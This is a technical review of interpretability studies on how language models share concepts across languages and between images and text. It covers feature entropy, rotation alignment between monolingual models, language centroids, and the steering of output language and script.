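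The swap answers part of the objection. The fitting text influences which vectors researchers choose, but Sonnet itself turned the altered hidden state into 长. If "big" had been only an artifact of the lens, exchanging it for "long" shouldn't have produced the right Chinese character. The English word vectors must contain something Sonnet can use to answer in Chinese, which supports the claim that the languages share components.

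But the swap doesn't show that the representation it changes is English. In the example with a single direction for largeness, the lens vector for "big" contains that direction because it makes the model write "big" in English text. Swapping the vector would change largeness to length, and the later layers would write 长 ("long"). A model that stored an English word and then translated it would also write 长. We call the vector English because the researchers used an English token to find it.

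Researchers could run the reverse experiment with a lens fitted on Chinese text, swapping its vectors for 大 ("big") and 长 ("long") while Sonnet answers the antonym question in English. If the answer became "long", Chinese word vectors would control an English answer, as English vectors control a Chinese one. The two experiments would then give no more reason to say that Sonnet thinks in English than that it thinks in Chinese. If the Chinese vectors changed only Chinese answers while the English vectors changed both, that would suggest English has a special role. The researchers would first have to confirm that the Chinese vectors work on Chinese prompts, because a poor lens could also make the swap fail.

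Even a successful reverse swap wouldn't rule out that Sonnet translates from English. A lens fitted on Chinese text finds whatever makes the model write 大 in Chinese, and if Sonnet translated from English words, that would include the direction for "big". Words without an exact equivalent might distinguish the two explanations. Chinese has different everyday words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger brother (弟弟), while English usually has just "brother". If the middle layers held only the English word, the later layers would have to get the brothers' relative age from somewhere else. Neither group has run these experiments, and He and colleagues leave causal tests of the features shared across languages to future work.

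## Models trained on chosen languages

Most of the models in these experiments were trained on many languages together, with far more English than any other language. The experiments therefore can't show whether shared features need a dominant language, or whether a model has to learn the languages together to form them. Results from the Japanese-trained models suggest that the training text determines which words are closest to the middle-layer representations, but those models had also learned English. Researchers have tried to separate these factors using small models whose training languages they can control.

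### Changing the share of English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first released in November 2025, studies four 12-layer models trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The models have the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. In the 90% model, each of those four made up 2.5% of the text, or roughly 90 million tokens. A later version of the paper adds a model trained on only the other four languages.

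The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, and the transcoders on equal numbers of hidden states from each, which avoids the distortions of a feature dictionary trained mostly on English.

To measure how many languages a feature serves, the researchers counted the short passages in each language on which it was active. If $A_l(f)$ is the count for feature $f$ in language $l$, the feature's multilingual score is the entropy $H(f)$ of its distribution over languages:

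$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_k A_k(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\,\ln p_l(f)$$

The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.69 for one split equally between two languages, and 1.61 for one split equally among all five. The researchers calculated it from the 100 passages on which each feature was most active. They averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

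The average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The paper calls this profile "U-shaped", although it is an upside-down U. It appeared with every share of English, including in the model trained without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Sharing in the middle layers therefore doesn't need English or any other dominant language. It may need a certain depth, because the score hardly varied between layers in 4-layer models trained on translated short stories.

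A high score doesn't prove that a feature has the same meaning in each language. A feature for commas would score highly, and so would one that responded to five unrelated words in five languages. Better evidence comes from attribution graphs for prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" and its translations. In all five languages, the path to the answer ran through groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. When the next word was a preposition, the features were mostly specific to one language, which agrees with Schut and colleagues' findings on grammatical words.

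The overlap between features specific to English and features specific to another language is hard to interpret. It grows in models trained on more English, which the paper treats as convergence towards English. The paper counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to both languages only if exactly half of its passages were in each, so the reported overlap of 77–84% should be practically impossible. The entropy profile doesn't have this problem.

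The first version describes its result as evidence for a "pivot language", by which the researchers meant a representation common to all the languages. They presented it as a challenge to the view that models think in English. In translation, by contrast, a pivot is usually a real language, such as English when someone translates Estonian into English and then into Thai. The abstract of the third version, from February 2026, uses "shared multilingual representations" instead, though "pivot language" remains in the introduction and some headings.

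### Why weaker languages do worse

A model can share its middle layers across languages and still be better in some languages than in others. The researchers compared graphs for prompts that the models answered correctly in English but not in other languages. One prompt was to give the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in the graphs for most of the other languages. The group was present in the model trained on 50% English.

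The graphs suggest that two mechanisms compete on this prompt, one that finds the opposite and one that copies "men". When the researchers strengthened the features for men and women and weakened the copying features, the model gave the correct Arabic answer. They tried multipliers of up to 30 to find a strength that worked. The later layers can evidently turn the shared features into an Arabic word. But such a strong intervention doesn't prove that the model made the original mistake because these features were too weak.

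The model trained on equal amounts of each language also performed badly in Arabic. It failed to complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" only in Arabic, and once again, strengthening the features for naming sports corrected the answer. Since this model was trained on as much Arabic text as English, the researchers looked for the cause in the tokens.

The tokenizer splits an Arabic word into 1.97 tokens on average and an English word into 1.53. More importantly, the researchers counted 89% of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", while Arabic "tafaqad" ("inspect") becomes "taf" and "qad", neither of which means anything. The first few layers have to reassemble the words before processing their meaning.

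Splitting words into more tokens seems to weaken the processing that follows. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connection between the input tokens and the features needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. Text in another language can therefore activate the same components as English text, but less strongly. This explanation is based on two tasks in small models, so it may not account for most failures in other languages.

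### Models that know only one language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language. The main versions have 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and they share no training text, vocabulary or weights. The researchers compared nine languages, which make 36 pairs. They found that at most 0.1% of the lines were in English in samples of the training text for the eight languages other than English.

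Because separately trained models have no common coordinates, Zhou and colleagues fitted a map between each pair of models, using about 5,000 sentences with their translations and keeping a fifth of them for testing. Let each row of $X$ be the representation of a sentence in, say, the English model, and the same row of $Y$ the representation of its translation in the German model. The map $W^\star$ is the matrix that brings the two sets closest together without stretching either:

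$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \|XW - Y\|_F^2$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ permits only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. Such a map can succeed only if the two models already arrange sentences in much the same way. The solution can be computed directly, without gradual training, as $W^\star = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

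The researchers applied the map to test sentences and found the nearest representation in the other model. At the last layer, the nearest representation was that of the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a map. The map worked best in layers 6 to 8. A more flexible linear map, which could also stretch the space, brought the representations closer together but found the correct translation only 81.4% of the time.

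To test whether the receiving model can use a rotated representation, the researchers adapted the patching method of Dumas and colleagues. Suppose that the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the equivalent German sentence about Japan. They took the English model's hidden states at "France", rotated them with the maps they had already fitted, and put them in place of the German model's hidden states at "Japan", from a chosen layer to the last. The patch counted as a success if "Paris" became more probable. The table gives the results for 870 pairs of countries:

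| What the researchers put into the German model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| its own hidden states for the other country | 98% |
| English hidden states, rotated | 85% |
| random vectors with the same mean and spread as English hidden states | about 50% |
| English hidden states, not rotated | below 50% |

The rotated English states succeeded in 66–85% of cases for French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, compared with 76–98% for the receiving model's own states. The data used to fit the maps included no facts about capitals and no hidden states from the middle of a sentence.

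The paper says the patch flips the prediction, but its measurements don't show that. "Paris" could become slightly more probable and still rank far below "Tokyo". A stricter test is whether the new capital gains more probability than the original one. The researchers say the flexible map fails this test, but give no result for the rotation. They also chose the best starting layer for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the rate for German was 79.7%.

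The results with random vectors show that 50% is the wrong baseline for some kinds of fact. When the model had to name a country's continent, it succeeded only 5.3% of the time with random vectors and 53.3% with rotated states. Rotated states did better than random vectors on all seven kinds of fact, and the difference was clear on the four with the most examples.

Similar representations can therefore form without joint training, and also without English, since the maps worked between pairs such as Chinese and Arabic too. The results fit the platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models trained on very different data converge towards a shared representation of reality. Part of the similarity inside multilingual models may exist because people describe much the same world in every language.

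Whether this convergence is greatest in the middle layers depends on the measure. Zhou and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of two sets of representations on a scale from 0 to 1. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for randomly paired sentences, but it hardly changed with depth. When they compared Goldfish models with models from another family that had learned the same language, CKA was lowest in the middle layers.

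### Adding a second language to English

Learning two languages together can also change how a model represents the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They asked whether, for example, a bilingual model would differ from an English-only one in where it places the English concept "wedding dress" between "red" and "white".

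They used the same kind of rotation to match each bilingual model with an English-only one, fitting it on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as red and white or individualism and collectivism. If $x_w^a$ is the representation of concept $w$ in model $a$, and $u^a$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

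$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_w \left|\,x_w^a \cdot u^a - x_w^b \cdot u^b\,\right|$$

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random values. The researchers subtracted this ordinary disagreement, so a result above zero means that the bilingual model differs more than chance variation in training would explain. They matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training, and used either the same English documents for both models or different ones:

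| What the two models have in common | English-only model | Bilingual model | Median, same documents | Median, different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount of English | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The medians were above zero in all four comparisons. The difference was close to zero in the token embeddings, grew through the middle layers, where it was largest on average, and shrank towards the output. A second language therefore affects English most in the layers where languages share the most features. A concept shared by English and Chinese may be a compromise between the two, rather than the English concept with Chinese words attached.

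In the first row of the table, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as its control, and in the second it saw half as much English. Either difference could move concepts even if the second language had no effect. Comparing English-only models after 1,500 and 3,000 steps would show how much. The same concept moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language, which is some evidence that the language itself has an effect. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual model from only one random starting point, so some of these reversals may be chance. They also didn't test whether the models' answers changed.

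### English and Mandarin in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compared existing models with very different amounts of Chinese in their training text. They grouped hidden states that lie close together and treated each cluster as a concept, instead of training a sparse dictionary. This method can capture concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

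They found the clusters in a mixture of English and Mandarin text, then processed 5,000 sentence pairs. For each sentence, they calculated the share of its activity in each cluster. If $p_{\text{en},c}$ and $p_{\text{zh},c}$ are the shares of cluster $c$ in the English sentence and its translation, their shared mass is

$$\sum_c \min(p_{\text{en},c},\,p_{\text{zh},c})$$

If an English sentence's activity is split 70/30 between two clusters and its translation's activity is split 40/60, their shared mass is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The researchers subtracted the shared mass of randomly paired sentences to isolate the overlap due to shared meaning.

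The remainder, averaged over all layers, was 0.0009 in GPT-2, 0.024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.039–0.049 in three sizes of Qwen3. Specht and colleagues conclude that concept sharing depends on training and isn't universal, and present this as a counterpoint to the platonic hypothesis.

The GPT-2 result is weak evidence against the hypothesis because OpenAI trained GPT-2 mainly on English, so it never learned Mandarin well enough to have Mandarin concepts to share. The separately trained Goldfish models are a better test because each learned its language. GPT-2's small size probably doesn't explain its result, because *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found multilingual features in models of about the same size and design that were trained on several languages. In Qwen3, sharing fell slightly as the models grew, although Anthropic had inferred from Claude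 3.5 Haiku that it increases with scale.

The depth of the peak is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Sharing was highest about 9% of the way through Llama and 17–25% of the way through the Qwen models, well before the middle. The method may be partly responsible. It left more than half of the tokens in a typical layer unclustered, and a larger proportion in later layers, so it could miss concepts that languages share there. Specht and colleagues also suggest that shared punctuation and sentence structure may explain some of the overlap.

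### Why sharing might peak in the middle

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the usual peak in the middle layers. They assume that text has a hidden hierarchy in which abstract content expands step by step into words, and that languages share the rules at the upper levels but have their own rules at the lower ones. They built artificial languages of this kind, for which they could work out the best possible way to predict the next token.

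In an invented example, a topic expands into two ideas, each idea into two words, and each word into two syllables, which are the tokens. Two languages share the rule that the topic "storm" expands into "wind" and "rain", but each has its own words for these ideas. The topic becomes "mofa teli suka bano" in one language and "kiru done pavi losha" in the other, and the two sentences have no syllables in common.

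Suppose a model has read the first sentence up to "ba" and has to predict "no". The best method, belief propagation, first works up from the syllables to the word and the idea they belong to. It then works back down from the idea that the next syllable should express to the word and finally the syllable. If each layer performs one step, this takes five layers.

A layer also has to keep earlier results that later layers need. In the theory, a result that is no longer needed fades by a constant factor at each layer, and a factor of one half fitted trained models well. For this example, the last column of the table gives a rough calculation of the strength of the results about ideas, which both languages share, as a fraction of the total strength of everything in the layer.

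| Layer | New result | Earlier results still present | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | current word | none | 0% |
| 2 | current idea | current word | 50% |
| 3 | next syllable's idea | current word, current idea (½) | 60% |
| 4 | next syllable's word | current word (½), current idea (¼) | 14% |
| 5 | next syllable | current word (¼), current idea (⅛) | 9% |

The shared part peaks in the middle layers because the model reaches the shared levels only after processing the input and has to leave them to produce output. It never reaches 100% because the model still needs information about the words. If the languages also shared rules for turning ideas into words, more layers would hold shared results, which would explain why closely related languages have more similar representations.

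Doshi and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on artificial languages with four levels of rules. They measured similarity with Information Imbalance, the comparison of neighbours that Acevedo and colleagues had applied to captions and photographs. In the trained models, similarity peaked in the middle layers, as predicted, and the peak was higher for languages that shared more rules. Two models trained separately, each on a different language, showed the same pattern, much as the Goldfish models had. Similarity was weaker when one language had less training text, because a model that hasn't learned the lower rules can't reach the shared rules above them.

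OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, had a similar profile on English and Polish sentences. This agreement supports the theory only modestly, because researchers already knew about the peak and designed the theory to explain it.

A new prediction provides a better test. In the example, layer 2 holds both the current idea, which is shared, and the current word, which it has carried over from layer 1. Removing whatever carries over should make the two languages look more alike. The researchers therefore found the matrix $A_\ell$ that best predicts each layer's hidden state from the previous layer's, and kept only the remainder, which they call layerwise novelty:

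$$n_\ell = h_\ell - A_\ell\,h_{\ell-1}$$

The researchers tested this on English sentences and their Polish and Romanian translations from the European Parliament, using OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. In most layers, the remainders were more similar across languages than the full hidden states were. Other theories in which layers add abstract information to what they carry over might predict the same result, so it supports this general idea more than the exact algorithm.

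The theory assumes that translations have identical content at the upper levels. *Double Trouble* suggests that real languages differ at those levels too, if adding a second language can change where a model places a wedding dress between red and white. The early peaks in Llama and Qwen don't fit the theory well either. The CKA results are a less serious problem, because Doshi and colleagues cite evidence that measures of overall arrangement are less reliable here than comparisons of neighbours. The rotation between Goldfish models, which the researchers judged by nearest neighbours, did work best in the middle layers.

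### Similar arrangements in different directions

A single model can arrange concepts similarly in two languages and still represent them along different directions. It might place "dog" near "cat" and far from "bridge" in both languages, but represent "dog" along one direction in English and another in Polish. Components that read the English direction would then be useless for Polish.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether their artificial languages shared common directions by training a simple classifier to recognise a shared upper-level symbol in one language and applying it to the other. When each sentence in the model's training text used only one language, the classifier transferred poorly, however much text the model had seen. It transferred well only if enough sentences mixed the two languages. Halving the proportion of mixed text roughly doubled the training text the model needed.

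On this account, similar representations require neither a dominant language nor joint training, and joint training produces shared components only if something in the text connects the languages. For the Goldfish models, a rotation fitted on translated sentences supplied the connection after training. In ordinary web text, it could come from pages that mix languages, or from names, numerals and punctuation that many languages write the same way. The artificial languages shared no such tokens, so results from them may overstate how much mixed text a real model needs.

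## Language identity in the middle layers

Doshi and colleagues theorize that a layer that holds an idea shared between languages also still holds the current language's word for it. A simpler view is that the early layers remove all trace of the input language and the late layers add the output language, so the layers in between have no trace of either. Martins and Dunn tested this simpler view in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* and concluded that these features are represented everywhere.

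### Distance to the average sentence

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At every layer, Martins and Dunn averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens into one vector and standardised the vectors. They then averaged all the vectors in each language to get its centroid. The three centroids cover the same content, so they differ only in language. In a layer without language information, a sentence would be equally far from all three.

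Nearly every sentence was closest to the centroid of its own language. At layer 8, halfway through the model, this was true of 99.7% of the Portuguese sentences, 98.4% of the Spanish and 99.1% of the French. At layers 1 and 16, the figure was above 99% for each language. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. When the researchers repeated the test with TED talks, the lowest was 92.1%.

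They also trained a linear classifier to recognise about 200 languages from vectors of this kind. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.91 at layer 1 and between 0.88 and 0.91 at every other layer. Guessing would score about 0.005. The middle layers did no worse than the last one. The classifier's success comes partly from differences in writing systems. Thai, the only language in the set written in its script, scored 0.99 or 1.00, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored 0.74–0.77. But script can't explain the score for Spanish, which rose from 0.93 at the first layer to 0.97 in the middle.

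Another test used 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn conclude that the model leans towards Spanish, but the nearest centroid varied a great deal from layer to layer:

| Layer | Nearest to Portuguese | Nearest to Spanish | Nearest to French |
|---|---|---|---|
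| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 11 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

None of these sentences could be French, yet at layer 15 even those that followed a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence were nearest to the French centroid. Almost all the parliamentary sentences were nearest to their own language's centroid at that layer. Something other than language must therefore have shifted the test sentences' representations, perhaps their length or their style, since they came from news sites. This makes the lean towards Spanish doubtful.

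In a better test, the researchers put an unambiguous Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each ambiguous one and averaged only the tokens of the ambiguous sentence. The average position of the ambiguous sentence shifted with the language of the sentence before it, most of all after French, and it shifted less in the first and last layers than in between. The ambiguous sentence had the same words each time, so the difference must come from the context, which means the middle layers hold more than a leftover trace of spelling.

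### Meaning and language in the same vector

Martins and Dunn go further and conclude that language is the main factor organising the vectors in every layer. Distance to a centroid can't establish this. Averaging 400,000 sentences cancels out most of what distinguishes their meanings, so the test detects language but never compares it with meaning. An invented example with two numbers per sentence shows the difference:

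| Sentence | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|
| "It is hot" in Portuguese | 4 | 1 |
| "It is cold" in Portuguese | −4 | 1 |
| "It is hot" in Spanish | 4 | −1 |
| "It is cold" in Spanish | −4 | −1 |

The centroids are (0, 1) for Portuguese and (0, −1) for Spanish. Each sentence is 4 units from its own centroid and $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.47$ units from the other, so all four are closer to their own language's centroid. A classifier that checks whether the second number is positive identifies the language of all four correctly. But each sentence is only 2 units from its translation and 8 units from the other sentence in its language. A later layer that reads only the first number would respond to heat the same way in both languages.

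The classifier would still be perfect if the language component were a hundred times smaller. A larger language component wouldn't remove the shared meaning either. With 1 for meaning and 4 for language, a sentence would be further from its translation than from another sentence in the same language, but the number for meaning would still be the same in both languages. Perfect classification is therefore compatible with shared concepts, whichever component is larger.

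The example's two languages lie on parallel lines, and real models can have a similar arrangement. *Multilingual Steering by Design* describes earlier work on XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019, in which languages occupied roughly parallel subspaces and shifting from one to another changed the model's predictions.

Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found a close match to the example in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They measured the cosine similarity of translations and tried to identify the language of a sentence in two ways. One was a linear classifier. The other looked up the sentences with the most similar vectors and chose their most common language. The table gives the F1 scores for one of their three test sets:

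| Layer | Similarity of translations | Linear classifier | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Middle | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Last | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Translations were most similar in the middle layer, where a sentence's neighbours also predicted its language least reliably, as we would expect if many of them were in other languages. The linear classifier did almost as well there as at the first layer because it could use the few directions that distinguish languages and ignore the rest. In the invented example, every sentence's nearest neighbour is in a different language. However, part of the drop to 0.55 may come from confusion between closely related languages.

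To find out which component dominates, researchers have to compare them directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with silhouette scores. If $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means a tight, separate group, and a negative score means the point lies closer to another group than to its own. The four invented sentences score 0.75 when grouped by meaning and −0.36 when grouped by language, even though a classifier can identify their language perfectly. Yang and colleagues took hidden states for the same questions in several languages and grouped them by language and by question. Grouping by language scored higher in the early and late layers, and grouping by question scored higher in the middle layers. This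 contradicts the claim that language dominates in every layer, at least for a larger model from the same family.

Plain cosine similarity can exaggerate in the opposite direction, making it look as if hardly any language information is left, because hidden states often have a large part in common whatever the text. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) averaged hidden states over whole prompts, much as Martins and Dunn did, but reported plain cosine similarity without standardising. From layer 6 to layer 55 of Qwen-3-32B, English prompts had a similarity of about 0.99 with their Spanish and French translations and 0.95–0.97 with the Arabic and Japanese ones. These high values may partly reflect what the hidden states have in common whatever the text. Suppose that all four invented sentences also have a third number, 10. The similarity of translations then rises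 from 0.88 to 0.98, but the similarity of "It is hot" and "It is cold" in the same language rises from −0.88 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the similarity of unmatched pairs.

The evidence refutes the strong claim that the middle layers contain no language information, but not the claim that translations share a component of meaning that later layers use. Support for the second claim comes mainly from concept patching and steering. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out language-independent concepts in these layers.

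Their study also covers only one small model, and averaging over a sentence probably makes language easier to detect. Every token in a French sentence is in a French context, so averaging preserves the language component while partly cancelling out the meanings of individual words. Model size seems to matter less. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that linear classifiers identified the language in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than 99% of the time from layer 14 of 32 onwards.

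### Features for a single language

A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Andrylie and colleagues looked for individual features that mark a language and then changed them. They used the same model as Martins and Dunn, with a dictionary of 131,072 features for each of its 16 layers, about two million in total.

For each feature, they calculated the share of tokens on which it was active in each of 15 languages. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy, much as in the study of models trained on different shares of English. For example, a feature active on 30% of German tokens, 6% of English tokens and no others has rescaled shares of 0.83 and 0.17, which give an entropy of 0.45. A feature equally active in all 15 languages would have an entropy of 2.71.

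A feature with low entropy isn't necessarily a useful marker, since it could be active on only one rare German word. The researchers therefore kept only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. They counted a feature as specific to one language if its activity in every other language was less than half of its maximum. The invented feature passes this test, but it would count as shared if its figure for English were 16%.

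Only 540 features, about one in 4,000, met all the conditions. The number is small partly because the conditions are strict. A feature for German cooking terms would fail because most German texts don't mention cooking. Another 503 features passed the frequency test but belonged to two or more languages. Those shared by two to eight languages were concentrated in the middle to late layers, like the language-specific ones, while those shared by nine to 15 were most common in earlier layers. Related languages, such as Russian and Bulgarian or the Romance languages, shared the most features.

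Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on other languages, though English was an exception. Adding these features while the model wrote without a prompt often switched its output to that language, but stronger steering produced more incoherent text. In one example, German features changed the text inside a Python print command to German but left the code itself in English. The features aren't always as specific as their labels suggest. One "Turkish" feature also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

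Features concentrated in the middle to late layers are compatible with a classifier that works equally well at every layer, because these dictionaries describe what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream, while Martins and Dunn measured the stream itself. Language information from the first layers can remain in the stream even if the next few layers add little more.

### Setting the output language

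The language of the input and the language of the answer can differ, and a model has to represent both. In the patching experiments by Qian and Scherrer, a hidden state copied from a successful translation prompt into a failing one could change the language of the answer. The table shows how far through each model the copied state first had each effect:

| Model | English as a default | Content | Other target languages |
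|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 47% of depth | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 59% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 44% | 75% |

In Gemma, the copied state switched 68–94% of outputs to English, depending on the language pair. It switched far fewer to other languages, at best 44% from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The choice between similar languages must depend largely on other token positions or on several layers together.

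The logit lens showed a similar pattern without any intervention. When Gemma translated from English into Norwegian, tokens in Latin letters had a total probability of about 0.50 up to layer 15, then 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. The probability of English grammatical words peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and fell almost to zero by the end. When Gemma translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, reached 0.38 at layer 24 and ended at 0.97. The predictions therefore seem to favour English and Latin script early on, before shifting to the language in the prompt.

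This signal behaves like a single direction. Adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts switched the output to English about as well as copying a whole state. But the direction doesn't correspond to a few features in the dictionary. The 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of it at layer 13 but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where it takes effect. Changing a handful of hand-checked language features left 95–100% of outputs in their original language, while copying or adding whole vectors switched 76–97% to English.

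For similar languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, the result was the reverse. Fifty features accounted for 91–95% of the difference, but changing them had no measurable effect on the output language. We therefore can't judge language's influence in a layer by counting the layer's language-specific features. Gemma's dictionary reconstructed the hidden states well, so these failures are informative. The dictionaries for Qwen and Llama reconstructed them too poorly for a useful test.

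In another experiment, Qian and Scherrer separated language from content inside a real hidden state by removing the features specific to one sentence and keeping those active in at least 90% of the successful prompts. At layer 16, the reduced state switched the output to English at least as often as the full state did, and its translations scored 4.6 points higher for similarity to the correct ones. Its translations scored 3.6 points lower than the full state's at layer 17 and 18.5 points lower at layer 28. Language and content are therefore partly separable in the middle of Gemma, as they are in the invented example.

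If late layers set the final language, training only those layers should correct a model that answers in the wrong one. Tamo and colleagues tested this on Qwen-3-32B, which answered 8% of multiple-choice questions in the intended language when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language. After they trained just its last two layers, it answered more than 99% in the intended language, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Training randomly chosen layers instead reduced accuracy to 2%. This shows that the last layers can control the output language, but not that they alone controlled it before the training.

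Other methods intervene earlier. *When Less Language is More* (2025) splits the hidden states into a shared subspace and an orthogonal language-specific one, and reports that removing the language-specific part while the model reasons improves reasoning in several languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* recommends steering at layers where the languages' vectors have a strong common direction but remain distinct. A layer with only shared information would contain nothing language-specific to steer with.

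### Choosing a script

Hindi speakers write Hindi in Devanagari but often use Latin letters online, so a model may have to choose a script even when the language and meaning are fixed. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in Llama and Aya models.

The models first copied words from one script into another. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the logit lens showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari letters appeared. Together they spell "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters. The English word "tiger" didn't appear, which isn't surprising because the task concerns sounds rather than meanings. But the example shows that Latin letters in the logit lens output aren't always a sign of English.

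Gurgurov and colleagues then compared sentences in Hindi and Arabic with the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could barely distinguish the scripts in the early layers but was nearly perfect in the late ones. The early result is surprising because the two versions contain different characters. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the classifier was accurate at most layers, so the poor early result in Llama may be due more to how the classifier was trained than to missing information. Other measures also showed the representations of the two scripts becoming more different in the later layers of both models.

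Adding the average difference between the scripts at every layer switched the output from one script to the other and largely preserved the meaning. A vector calculated from Hindi and Arabic also turned most Russian, Greek, Chinese and Thai output into Latin letters. In the opposite direction, the resulting script varied. Polish sometimes shifted towards Cyrillic, French towards Arabic script and Indonesian towards Thai. The vector seems to separate Latin script from all others, without specifying which other script to use.

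The researchers traced much of the choice of script to a few attention heads between layers 20 and 30 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five heads with their outputs on the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this for every new token, all the answers switched to Devanagari. Replacing the outputs of only the top three heads, or of five random heads, switched none. The reverse replacement switched 77% of answers from Devanagari to Latin letters.

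Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also worked for most of the five other languages tested, including Russian and Japanese, so languages can share components even for a choice as superficial as script. When the researchers switched off the ten most influential heads, 20% of the answers to Devanagari prompts came out in Latin letters, but none of the Latin answers changed to Devanagari.

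## Features that respond to both images and text

A feature that responds to both a photograph of a bridge and the bridge's name in Greek is better evidence of a concept that doesn't depend on the type of input than a feature that responds to Hindi in both Latin and Devanagari letters. The model receives both scripts as text tokens, but it receives a photograph in a very different form. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both images and text, but showed only a few. In 2026, other researchers counted such features in open models. Their estimates range from less than 5% of features to about a quarter, depending on the model, the dictionary and the definition of a shared feature.

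### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features. They chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than the feed-forward blocks, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several layers produce together should be easier to find there.

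One feature in the largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave Sonnet the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In all six languages, this feature had the highest average activity in the dictionary. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

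A dictionary trained on images with captions might learn one feature for both just because they often occur together. A dictionary trained only on text can't learn a feature this way, so if an image activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature, the image's hidden state must lie partly along a direction that Sonnet also uses for text about the bridge.

Holding the feature at ten times its highest normal activity made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The later layers therefore respond to the feature, at least at a strength that never occurs naturally. The experiment used text prompts, so it doesn't show that Sonnet relies on the feature to recognise the bridge in a photograph. Removing the feature while Sonnet describes such a photograph would be a better test.

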